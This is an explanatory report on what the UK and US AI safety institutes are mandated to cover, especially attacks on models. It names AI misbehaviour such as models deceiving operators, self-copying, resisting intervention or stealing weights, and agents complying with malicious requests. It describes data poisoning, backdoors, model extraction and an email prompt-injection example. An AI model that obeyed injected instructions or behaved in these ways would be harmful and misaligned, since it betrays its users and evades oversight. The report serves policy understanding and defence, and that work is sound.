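# What National AI Safety Institutes Are Mandated to Cover, and Whether That Includes Attacks on AI Models

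## What are national AI safety institutes, and what threatens the models themselves?

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of text, images or other data. The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections work.

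An institute's mandate is the set of tasks and subjects that a law, a minister or its own published agenda gives it. Most of the mandates grew out of worries about what people might do with powerful models, such as planning a cyberattack, and about models that escape human control. But people can also attack a model itself by corrupting the data it learns from, altering it, copying it or taking it over while it works. It is much less clear which public body should deal with these attacks.

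### Origin and functions

The first AI safety institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a "first wave" that shares one design. The paper describes the institutes as they were in 2024, and some of its details are out of date. For example, the UK and US bodies have both changed their names since.

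The summit shaped the design of the institutes. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments traced the substantial risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

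Araujo and colleagues found that the three institutes had several traits in common. All were part of government. The UK institute sat in the science department, the US one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one in an agency under the economy ministry. All were technical bodies, and the UK and US ones recruited well-known AI researchers. All had a fairly narrow subject, the safety of advanced AI, and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. None was a regulator, and Araujo and colleagues thought this helped because it spared small expert teams the procedures and political fights that come with regulatory powers.

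Evaluations were the core of the work. The AI Security Institute, the UK body's name since February 2025, reported that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. It used three methods. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length, scenario by scenario. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, testers give some people access to AI and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. The institute stressed that these evaluations do not certify a model as safe, and it keeps some results secret because they are sensitive.

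Around the evaluations, Araujo and colleagues placed three functions:

- **Research** develops better tests and studies how to make models safer.
- **Standards** turn the results into common methods and guidelines for companies. The US institute's 2024 draft guidance on managing misuse risk is an early example.
- **Cooperation** links governments, companies and researchers, so that they share findings and sometimes test models together.

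The three institutes differed considerably in their resources and research plans. The UK had put about £100 million into its institute, which had dozens of researchers. The US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan planned to use tests that other institutes had built and to do no research and development of its own.

Cooperation has grown since then. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network of institutes now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some countries also work together in pairs. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*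 (2026), the two governments will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards.

### Why the mandate matters

An institute's mandate determines what its staff work on, even if the institute cannot give orders. A team of a dozen, or even a few hundred, cannot study every way AI might go wrong, and a subject outside the mandate has no budget and no staff assigned to it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the UK institute to support the country's private AI testing firms. They accept that this would go beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Limited staff would also constrain any proposal to add attacks on models to an institute's mandate.

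The mandate also affects access to models. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on goodwill, including that of the US government. In autumn 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The US government dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the length of the interruption at 17 days.

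For attacks on models, the kind of access matters as much as the timing. A tester who can only put questions to a finished model sees its answers, but not the data that went into it or who handled it along the way. To look for tampering, an institute would probably have to ask companies for more access than it needs to test for dangerous abilities, and without a mandate it would have a weak case for asking.

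Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe its scope as unsettled. Four cities are competing to host it, but Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, considers the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies, and what happens when researchers find a serious risk far more important than the choice of city.

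Araujo and colleagues noted the worry that new institutes might duplicate existing bodies and make it unclear who is responsible, but they also pointed out that redundancy can provide extra lines of defence. A gap in coverage is worse than an overlap, because each agency may assume that another is handling the problem.

### Where attacks enter a model's life

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, sets out the standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. Staff from both the US and UK institutes helped write it, so the institutes have people who know the subject, whether or not their mandates cover it. The attacks are easiest to follow through the four stages of a model's life: data collection, training, release and use.

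**Data collection.** Developers of large models need enormous amounts of text and take much of it from the public internet. *Data poisoning* means placing material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads whatever the pages contain at the time. Without breaking into anything, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. For example, someone could buy the address of a defunct site that reviewed child car seats and fill it with false safety ratings. A model trained on the list may later repeat those ratings to parents.

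**Training.** During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The first round uses general data to give the model its broad abilities. Later rounds use smaller sets of examples and human ratings to make it helpful and discourage harmful answers. Poisoned data can enter in these later rounds too, because developers often collect the examples and ratings from many people.

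An attacker who controls a model can change its behaviour by altering its parameters directly, without touching the training data. This is called *model poisoning*. Vassilev and colleagues think attackers have a particular opportunity here because so many companies build on models that somebody else has trained. For example, a firm might download a free model to sort job applications, without knowing that its supplier has rigged it to favour any application containing a certain odd phrase. This hidden behaviour, which appears only when a particular trigger is present, is called a *backdoor*. Poisoning either the data or the model can create one. Ordinary testing may well miss it, because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers have found backdoors that survive when the new owner trains the model further, and some that survive extra safety training.

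A developer can publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, or keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. Nobody needs to steal published parameters, but anyone can alter a copy and pass it on. *Theft of the model* becomes worthwhile when the parameters are private. The thief may break into the company's computers and take the file, or use *model extraction*, which means sending the model many carefully chosen questions and working out its design or parameters from the answers. A rival of a translation service, for instance, might submit many sentences and use the translations to build an imitation cheaply.

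Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that extraction cannot produce an exact copy of a model, though an attacker may reconstruct one that performs about as well. Researchers have recovered some details of the internal design and one layer of the parameters from the large language models behind commercial chatbots. Even partial extraction can help an attacker, because many other attacks work better when the attacker knows a model's internal details.

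**Use.** Once in service, a model reads outside material such as web pages, documents and messages. *Prompt injection* here means hiding instructions in that material to redirect the model. For example, a stranger might email someone who uses an AI assistant to sort their inbox, and include a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement. The owner sees nothing odd, and the assistant may comply. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so they can't reliably tell the owner's request from a sentence in a stranger's email. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages, because an attacker who hijacks one can control those actions as well as its answers.

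These attacks can be sorted by the three classic aims of information security: *confidentiality* (secrets stay secret), *integrity* (nobody has secretly altered the system) and *availability* (the system works when people need it). Vassilev and colleagues use the same scheme but, as is usual in their field, put confidentiality under privacy.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker controls | Aim chiefly at risk |
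|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection, later rounds of training | Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Integrity, availability |
| Training, release | Model poisoning | The parameters | Integrity, availability |
| Release, use | Theft of the model | Access to its answers, or to the computers that store it | Confidentiality |
| Use | Prompt injection | Something the model reads | All three |

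Availability is perhaps the least obvious of the three. An attacker may simply want to make a model so slow or unreliable that people stop using it, rather than make it produce a particular false output. Models also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their scheme, but users may find it hard to tell a sabotaged model from a bad one.

### Harm with a model and harm to a model

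A fraudster could use a chatbot to steal money in two ways. One is to misuse a working model by asking it to write convincing emails in a bank's name. The other is to tamper with the model itself by planting false pages in its training data, so that it sends the bank's customers to a fake website. Tests for dangerous abilities and stricter refusals may stop the misuse, but they do little about the tampering, because the chatbot's users are only asking for their bank's address.

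Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two in a similar way. Besides the three classic aims, they list a separate goal for attackers of generative AI, "misuse enablement", where the attacker bypasses a model's restrictions to use it for harm. Such an attack belongs to both categories, and other cases are also hard to classify.

The first institutes gave some attention to attacks on models. The UK institute's early tests looked at whether users could get around a model's safeguards with prompts, and the US institute's 2024 plans mentioned best practices for model security, as Araujo and colleagues record. Still, neither of the two dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, misuse and loss of control, quite describes an outsider who corrupts somebody else's model. Such an attack is also not clearly a matter for the agencies that defend computer networks, since someone who buys an old web address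 to poison a model may never touch a network those agencies guard. This leaves it unclear who is responsible for finding out whether a model that millions of people rely on has been poisoned.

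## How is the UK institute's remit defined?

Ministers created the UK institute and set its remit without an Act of Parliament, and the institute's researchers filled in the detail. The remit is therefore spread across three sets of documents: the policy paper that founded the institute in November 2023, the statement and letter in which Peter Kyle, then science secretary, explained its new name in February 2025, and the institute's own research agenda. The founding paper includes protecting models from attack in the institute's scope, but Kyle's statement and letter do not mention it. The research agenda includes it as one of several plans for work on safeguards, the technical measures that stop a model from being misused or taken over.

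### A remit without a statute

The institute's founding paper is a command paper, a policy document that the UK government formally presents to Parliament, which needs no vote and creates no legal duties. Under the paper, the institute could adjust its activities within its headline mission, and the government expected the first areas of testing to grow. The government promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The institute would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

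The legal position has hardly changed since. In the report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise. They also found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and that the institute has relied on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talented staff.

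Because the institute's remit is set informally, a minister could add data poisoning, a type of attack on models, to its priorities with a letter, much as Kyle added a team on criminal misuse. No law obliges the institute to study the subject, so the next minister could drop it just as easily.

### The founding document of 2023

The UK government stated in 2023 that both AI safety and AI security were within the institute's remit. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security as protecting AI models, and systems that contain them, from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information about them. This covered ordinary cyberattacks as well as attacks that exploit how AI models learn and work, known as adversarial machine learning. Data poisoning is a standard topic in adversarial machine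 learning, so it fell within the remit under this definition.

The remit also included both models that anyone can download and those that companies keep private. It covered narrow AI, which performs one specific task, if the system could do a great deal of harm.

The practical programme was narrower than the definitions. The government expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities** are abilities that malicious people could exploit, for example in cybercrime, disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
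- **Societal impacts** include biased outputs, discrimination, harm to privacy and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security** concerns how well a system's safeguards hold up.
- **Loss of control** concerns models that might deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human attempts to intervene.

The third area sounds closest to attacks on models, and under it the institute's testers would try realistic attacks on whole systems and examine individual safeguards. But the government's stated reason for this work was that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI, whether by breaking the safeguards or by exploiting poorly protected parameters. The government was mainly concerned with attackers who wanted to use a model for harm, and gave little attention to those who wanted to corrupt it for other users.

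The government came closer to including attacks on models when it suggested, as one research idea, that the institute might develop techniques to analyse training data "for bias or otherwise concerning properties". Such a tool could perhaps have found text that an attacker had planted, although the government did not mention poisoning as a use for it.

### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later in a written ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He described the institute's subject as serious AI risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are crimes or attacks that people might commit with the help of a working model.

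He also mentioned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In context, this meant models that act without people directing them, not models that an outsider had tampered with.

Kyle excluded two subjects, freedom of speech and bias. He said in the statement that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which reads as a description of existing practice. In a letter of the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which is closer to an instruction.

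The government gave several reasons for the change. Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. The government also said that the change would bring the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in Kyle's department were already dealing with bias. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

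Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the UK institute's scope. He feared that this would leave a range of harms unaddressed, even though the government had earlier promised to tackle them through the institute.

The disagreement is partly about whether anything had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's "essential remit" and the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". The 2023 paper does not support this claim on bias. The government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the institute's early tests, and had proposed tools for finding bias in training data. Kyle may still have been right about how the staff spent most of their time, since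 the paper only set out what the government intended. His claim also fits poorly with his announcement, in the same statement, of a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

The renaming also changed the meaning of "security", though this was less noticed. AI security meant protecting AI from attackers in the government's 2023 paper, but by 2025 it had come to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to cause harm and from AI that nobody controls. When the institute was renamed, the minister's account of its work left out protecting AI from attackers.

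Kyle listed partners that deal with attacks on AI models, among them the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which he called the national technical authority for cybersecurity, "including AI". He did not forbid the institute to work on such attacks, and he did not set out who should do what, though a reader could reasonably infer that protecting models was mainly the partners' job.

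### Where the research agenda puts data poisoning

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a much fuller account. It is undated, but it uses the new name and describes one line of work as new for 2025. The institute weighs how severe and widespread a harm could be, whether it threatens national security, how much the most advanced models add to it, and whether a government research body is best placed to find a solution. It names six risk domains:

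- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to support or carry out cyberattacks.
- **Dual-use science:** the misuse of models that are very capable at scientific work.
- **Criminal misuse:** people using AI to help with other kinds of crime.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI that escapes control or causes harm without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as the economy and society come to depend on AI.
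- **Human influence:** AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

The renaming appears to have changed less than its critics feared. Under two of these domains, the institute still planned to study manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, disruption of the labour market and excessive reliance on AI. Much of the 2023 "societal impacts" programme survived, but not the work on bias and discrimination.

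The agenda mentions data poisoning outside its six domains, in the section on solutions, under "Safeguard Analysis". There the AI Security Institute describes two kinds of adversary. One misuses an AI system's abilities to cause large-scale harm, and the other disrupts a deployed system to destroy data or damage something critical.

The completed work that the institute describes there deals mainly with misuse. Its specialists tried to *jailbreak* models, which means getting around their safeguards. They tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter harmful requests and answers. They also attacked services that let customers train a company's model further, and methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Some of these experiments altered the model, but they still tested whether an attacker could remove its protections. The institute also built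 AgentHarm, a set of tests for agents, and found that leading models complied surprisingly often with malicious requests, even without a jailbreak.

The institute's future objectives include "Defending against 3rd party attacks", which covers outsiders who corrupt someone else's model. It warns that data poisoning, prompt injection or model poisoning could let an adversary control "the actions or goals of otherwise benign AI systems". An agent might then leak sensitive information or do much other harm. The institute also mentions "broad attacks on the availability of critical AI systems", which aim to stop those systems from working.

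Two other objectives on the same list are to develop better tests of defences against poisoning and to find better ways to detect poisoning or limit its damage. These entries are good evidence that the institute regards attacks on models as part of its work. They are weaker evidence of how much of that work it has done, because the institute describes the list as a sample of topics it plans to address. By contrast, it had already built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse.

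Where poisoning sits in the agenda may affect how the institute studies it. In a risk domain such as cyber misuse, researchers first work out who might cause harm and how, then build tests and look for remedies. Research on safeguards usually starts with a defence and tries to break it. This works well for jailbreaking, because the developer has normally installed some safeguards. With poisoning, there may be no defence to test, and the first task is to find out whether anyone has tampered with the data.

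Two of the risk domains also touch on attacks against models or declines in their performance. Under autonomous systems, the institute plans to test whether an AI could plant weaknesses in a developer's software, or break into the developer's computers and copy a model's parameters. Here the model's attacker is another AI. Under societal resilience, the institute wants to track risks to health and security from unreliable AI outputs, which could include outputs from a model whose performance has declined, whether or not anyone caused the decline.

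The published agenda is an incomplete guide to the institute's work. The institute says it cannot disclose all its methods and objectives because some are sensitive, so it may do more on attacks than it says. Since the agenda came out, it has published a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It also expects its list of risk domains to change as evidence comes in, so poisoning could become a domain without a change in the law.

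### Access that companies can refuse

The institute has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation since it was founded. In 2023 the leading companies had pledged priority access to their systems for the institute's predecessor, and the UK government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute. The government described the pledge as covering AI systems and did not mention training data.

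The dispute of September 2026 showed how much depended on that goodwill. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to hold back models to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity. The news site Politico had reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day. An unnamed US official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

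By then, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request also concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers.

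The institute's staff missed the chance to find problems in Opus 5.5 before its release, when the company could still fix them without affecting users. Once the model was on sale, they could presumably use the public version. They did not have that option with Mythos 5.1, which had no public version.

Access returned after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The 17-day figure for the interruption is the time between that report and Politico's. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request became public.

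The settlement restored the old arrangement without strengthening it. As The Straits Times reported, American developers can again give the British government early access without running afoul of their own government, but they are not required to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in the UK's framework. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

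Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that leading AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. The institute can warn a company about such a security weakness and advise on a remedy, but here too it cannot order the company to act.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute has influence over ministers. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a warning about the pace of AI development, which the institute posted the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

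The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and serious harm could follow. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

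These passages concern loss of control, one of the two dangers that governments named at Bletchley Park in 2023. Burnham himself raised the other, misuse, when he told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The public debate about the institute's work thus still centred on what AI might do, or help people to do.

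Burnham responded by announcing new tasks for the institute, so its remit again grew by announcement, as it had in 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. The government had also put another £500 million towards projects including frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

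Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and he suggested that they might work inside the AI companies. Experts there could see how a company collects and handles its training data, so the proposal could matter for attacks on models. For now, Burnham has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

### Whether legislation is coming

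Ministers plan to legislate, mainly through an existing cybersecurity bill. On 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address.

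The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also require serious attacks to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours and introduce larger fines for companies that cut corners. In October the government also planned to tighten critical infrastructure companies' duty to report security breaches involving AI, according to Butcher.

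A further amendment would go beyond reporting. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the government tabled a clause in mid-October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model.

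Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had little time to examine it. She mainly argues that Britain depends on foreign models and could drive them away. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. If compulsory testing made companies more reluctant to launch in Britain, the country could lose access to the models it most wanted to examine.

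The September dispute is the obvious argument for such a power, but only a partial one. A British law could have penalised Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1, but the pressure from the White House would have remained, and the company would have had to choose between the two governments.

Even if the clause becomes law, it may do little to define the institute's remit. According to Smith, the new powers belong to the government and apply to a model because an essential service depends on it. After an attack on such a model, officials could inspect the developer and demand tests, but the powers would not in themselves require the institute to look for poisoned data. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass it. The office's summary of the bill that day included the rules for essential services and the reporting deadline,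 but no powers over AI developers.

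## What has the US center been told to do?

The US center got its current mandate in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told its staff to measure dangerous abilities in AI models, help make AI systems more secure, and look for backdoors in the systems of America's adversaries. He did not tell them to look for backdoors in American models.

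A year later, President Donald Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, the main role in choosing which new models the government should see before release. The agency chooses them by measuring their cyber capabilities, but those measurements do not show whether anyone has tampered with a model.

### The instructions of June 2025

Lutnick set the remit by announcement, much as Peter Kyle had done in Britain four months earlier. The center remained part of NIST and became the main government contact for companies that want help with testing or securing commercial AI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave the center six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary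 of Commerce Howard Lutnick*:

- **Security guidance:** work with the rest of NIST on ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- **Capability evaluations:** sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. The center should concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
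- **International comparison:** assess what US and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign AI, and who is ahead.
- **Adversaries' systems:** look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could come from using these systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".
- **Coordination:** develop and run evaluations with other agencies, including the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services.
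- **Diplomacy:** resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

Capability evaluations, security guidance and the search for backdoors address different risks. Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to help its staff handle payments. A capability evaluation would measure whether criminals could use the same model to break into the bank's computers. Security work would examine whether a stranger could hijack the assistant with instructions hidden in an invoice. A search for backdoors would try to find out whether someone had trained the model to approve any payment containing a certain phrase. A model that is useless to hackers and good at ignoring hidden instructions could still contain such a backdoor.

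### Who would look for a poisoned American model?

The backdoor task is limited to adversaries' systems, but American models could be tampered with too. A foreign intelligence service could poison the public web pages that American companies train their models on, so the nationality of a model's developer is weak evidence of who may have tampered with its data. The limit still makes some sense, because a hostile government could order a company under its control to plant a backdoor, while an American developer has no obvious reason to plant one in its own product.

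Some products are also hard to assign to one country. If an American firm downloads a Chinese model, trains it further and sells it under its own name, its customers are still partly using an adversary's system. Lutnick's wording seems broad enough to include that case, but it does not include a model that an American company built from scratch and an outsider poisoned.

Two other passages could cover such a model. The task of improving security applies to AI systems in general, so the center could advise American developers on keeping poisoned material out of their data. Lutnick's general aim for the Commerce Department was wider, as it included identifying vulnerabilities and threats "within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". A backdoor is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, so examining an American model for one would probably be within the center's remit.

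Permission is weaker than an instruction, however, and the center would also need the developer's consent, because the agreements are voluntary.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

The center has published at least two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The first appeared on 30 September 2025, and the second, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. In a letter to two White House officials, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, credited the center with showing the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones in ability (Budd, 2026). He also wrote that it had found "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models, and that this had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

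Budd did not mention backdoors, and a security vulnerability is weak evidence of one. Many vulnerabilities come from poor workmanship. For example, a developer may have spent too little effort teaching a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore a stranger's instructions. Testers can measure such weaknesses by trying the attacks and counting how often they succeed. But a model might fail such a test without containing a backdoor, which somebody has to plant.

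The findings Budd cited therefore match the comparison task and part of the task on adversaries' systems. They give companies a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they do not establish that the developer or the Chinese government sabotaged the models.

### Security work with American companies

The center has also looked for weaknesses in American models. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how the center's staff worked with both companies to identify security issues in their advanced systems and improve how they measure security. The UK institute took part. Both companies then published accounts of the resulting improvements.

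The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025, gave the center a separate basis for this work. Under the plan, Trump asked the center to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. NIST added that the center had already been helping American developers in this area for a year.

The collaboration is the best evidence that the backdoor instruction does not limit the center's security work to foreign models. When a company cooperates, it can fix the flaws the center finds. However, NIST's short account does not mention poisoned training data, and testing a finished system for ways to break in would not necessarily reveal it.

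In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that evaluators can test these companies' models before and after public release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the agreements, some of them on unreleased models.

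Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. These versions suit capability evaluations, because a model's refusals to answer dangerous questions may hide what it can do. They are less suited to a search for tampering, because they may behave differently from the versions customers receive. Testers would therefore want to examine the released versions too.

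The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. That could help counter attacks on models, since intelligence agencies may know which attackers are active and what they are trying. However, the stated purpose is to evaluate capabilities and risks related to national security, and Edwards does not mention any check on where training data came from.

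Two smaller projects may be more useful for this purpose. In March 2026 the center partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. Companies guard their training data closely, so a method that let an inspector check it without taking a copy could remove one obstacle to looking for poisoning. The center also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to help organisations adopt them securely, which requires some protection against prompt injection.

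The center's newest public project concerns misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the center about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, said the government had chosen chemistry.

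### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a process that runs as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
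3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can help strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, against cyberattacks.

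Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing system. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer for a model.

The order does not name the US center. The secretaries of the treasury, defense (through the NSA) and homeland security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) lead the work. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the people they must consult. The center could still contribute to the tests, but the order does not guarantee it a role.

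#### Does it cover attacks on models?

The order mainly covers what models can do to computers, and includes little about what people can do to models. Its threshold depends entirely on cyber capability. A medical chatbot with no hacking ability would fall below the threshold even if millions of patients relied on it, so the NSA would have no reason under this process to check whether anyone had poisoned the chatbot. The agencies could look for tampering in a model above the threshold, but the order doesn't require them to.

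The order does address theft. Trump made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, which would include the parameters of private models. He also made the government's access to unreleased models subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, because officials could leak a model or lose it to spies.

Two other provisions relate to attacks on models but don't clearly cover them. One created a clearinghouse where the government and industry find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This should help with flaws in the program that stores or runs a model. It would help less with a backdoor in the model's parameters, because there may be no faulty line of code to replace and the developer might have to retrain the model.

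The other provision directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It may not cover someone who poisons a model by buying a defunct website, because that person may not have used AI or broken into a computer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards AI security, meaning the protection of AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. That description fits the provisions on theft better than the order's central test. The analysis also suggests how poisoning could come up in the process. Participating companies may face more probing questions about their model's design, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming, and officials who ask how a company collected and checked its data may learn something about its exposure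 to poisoning.

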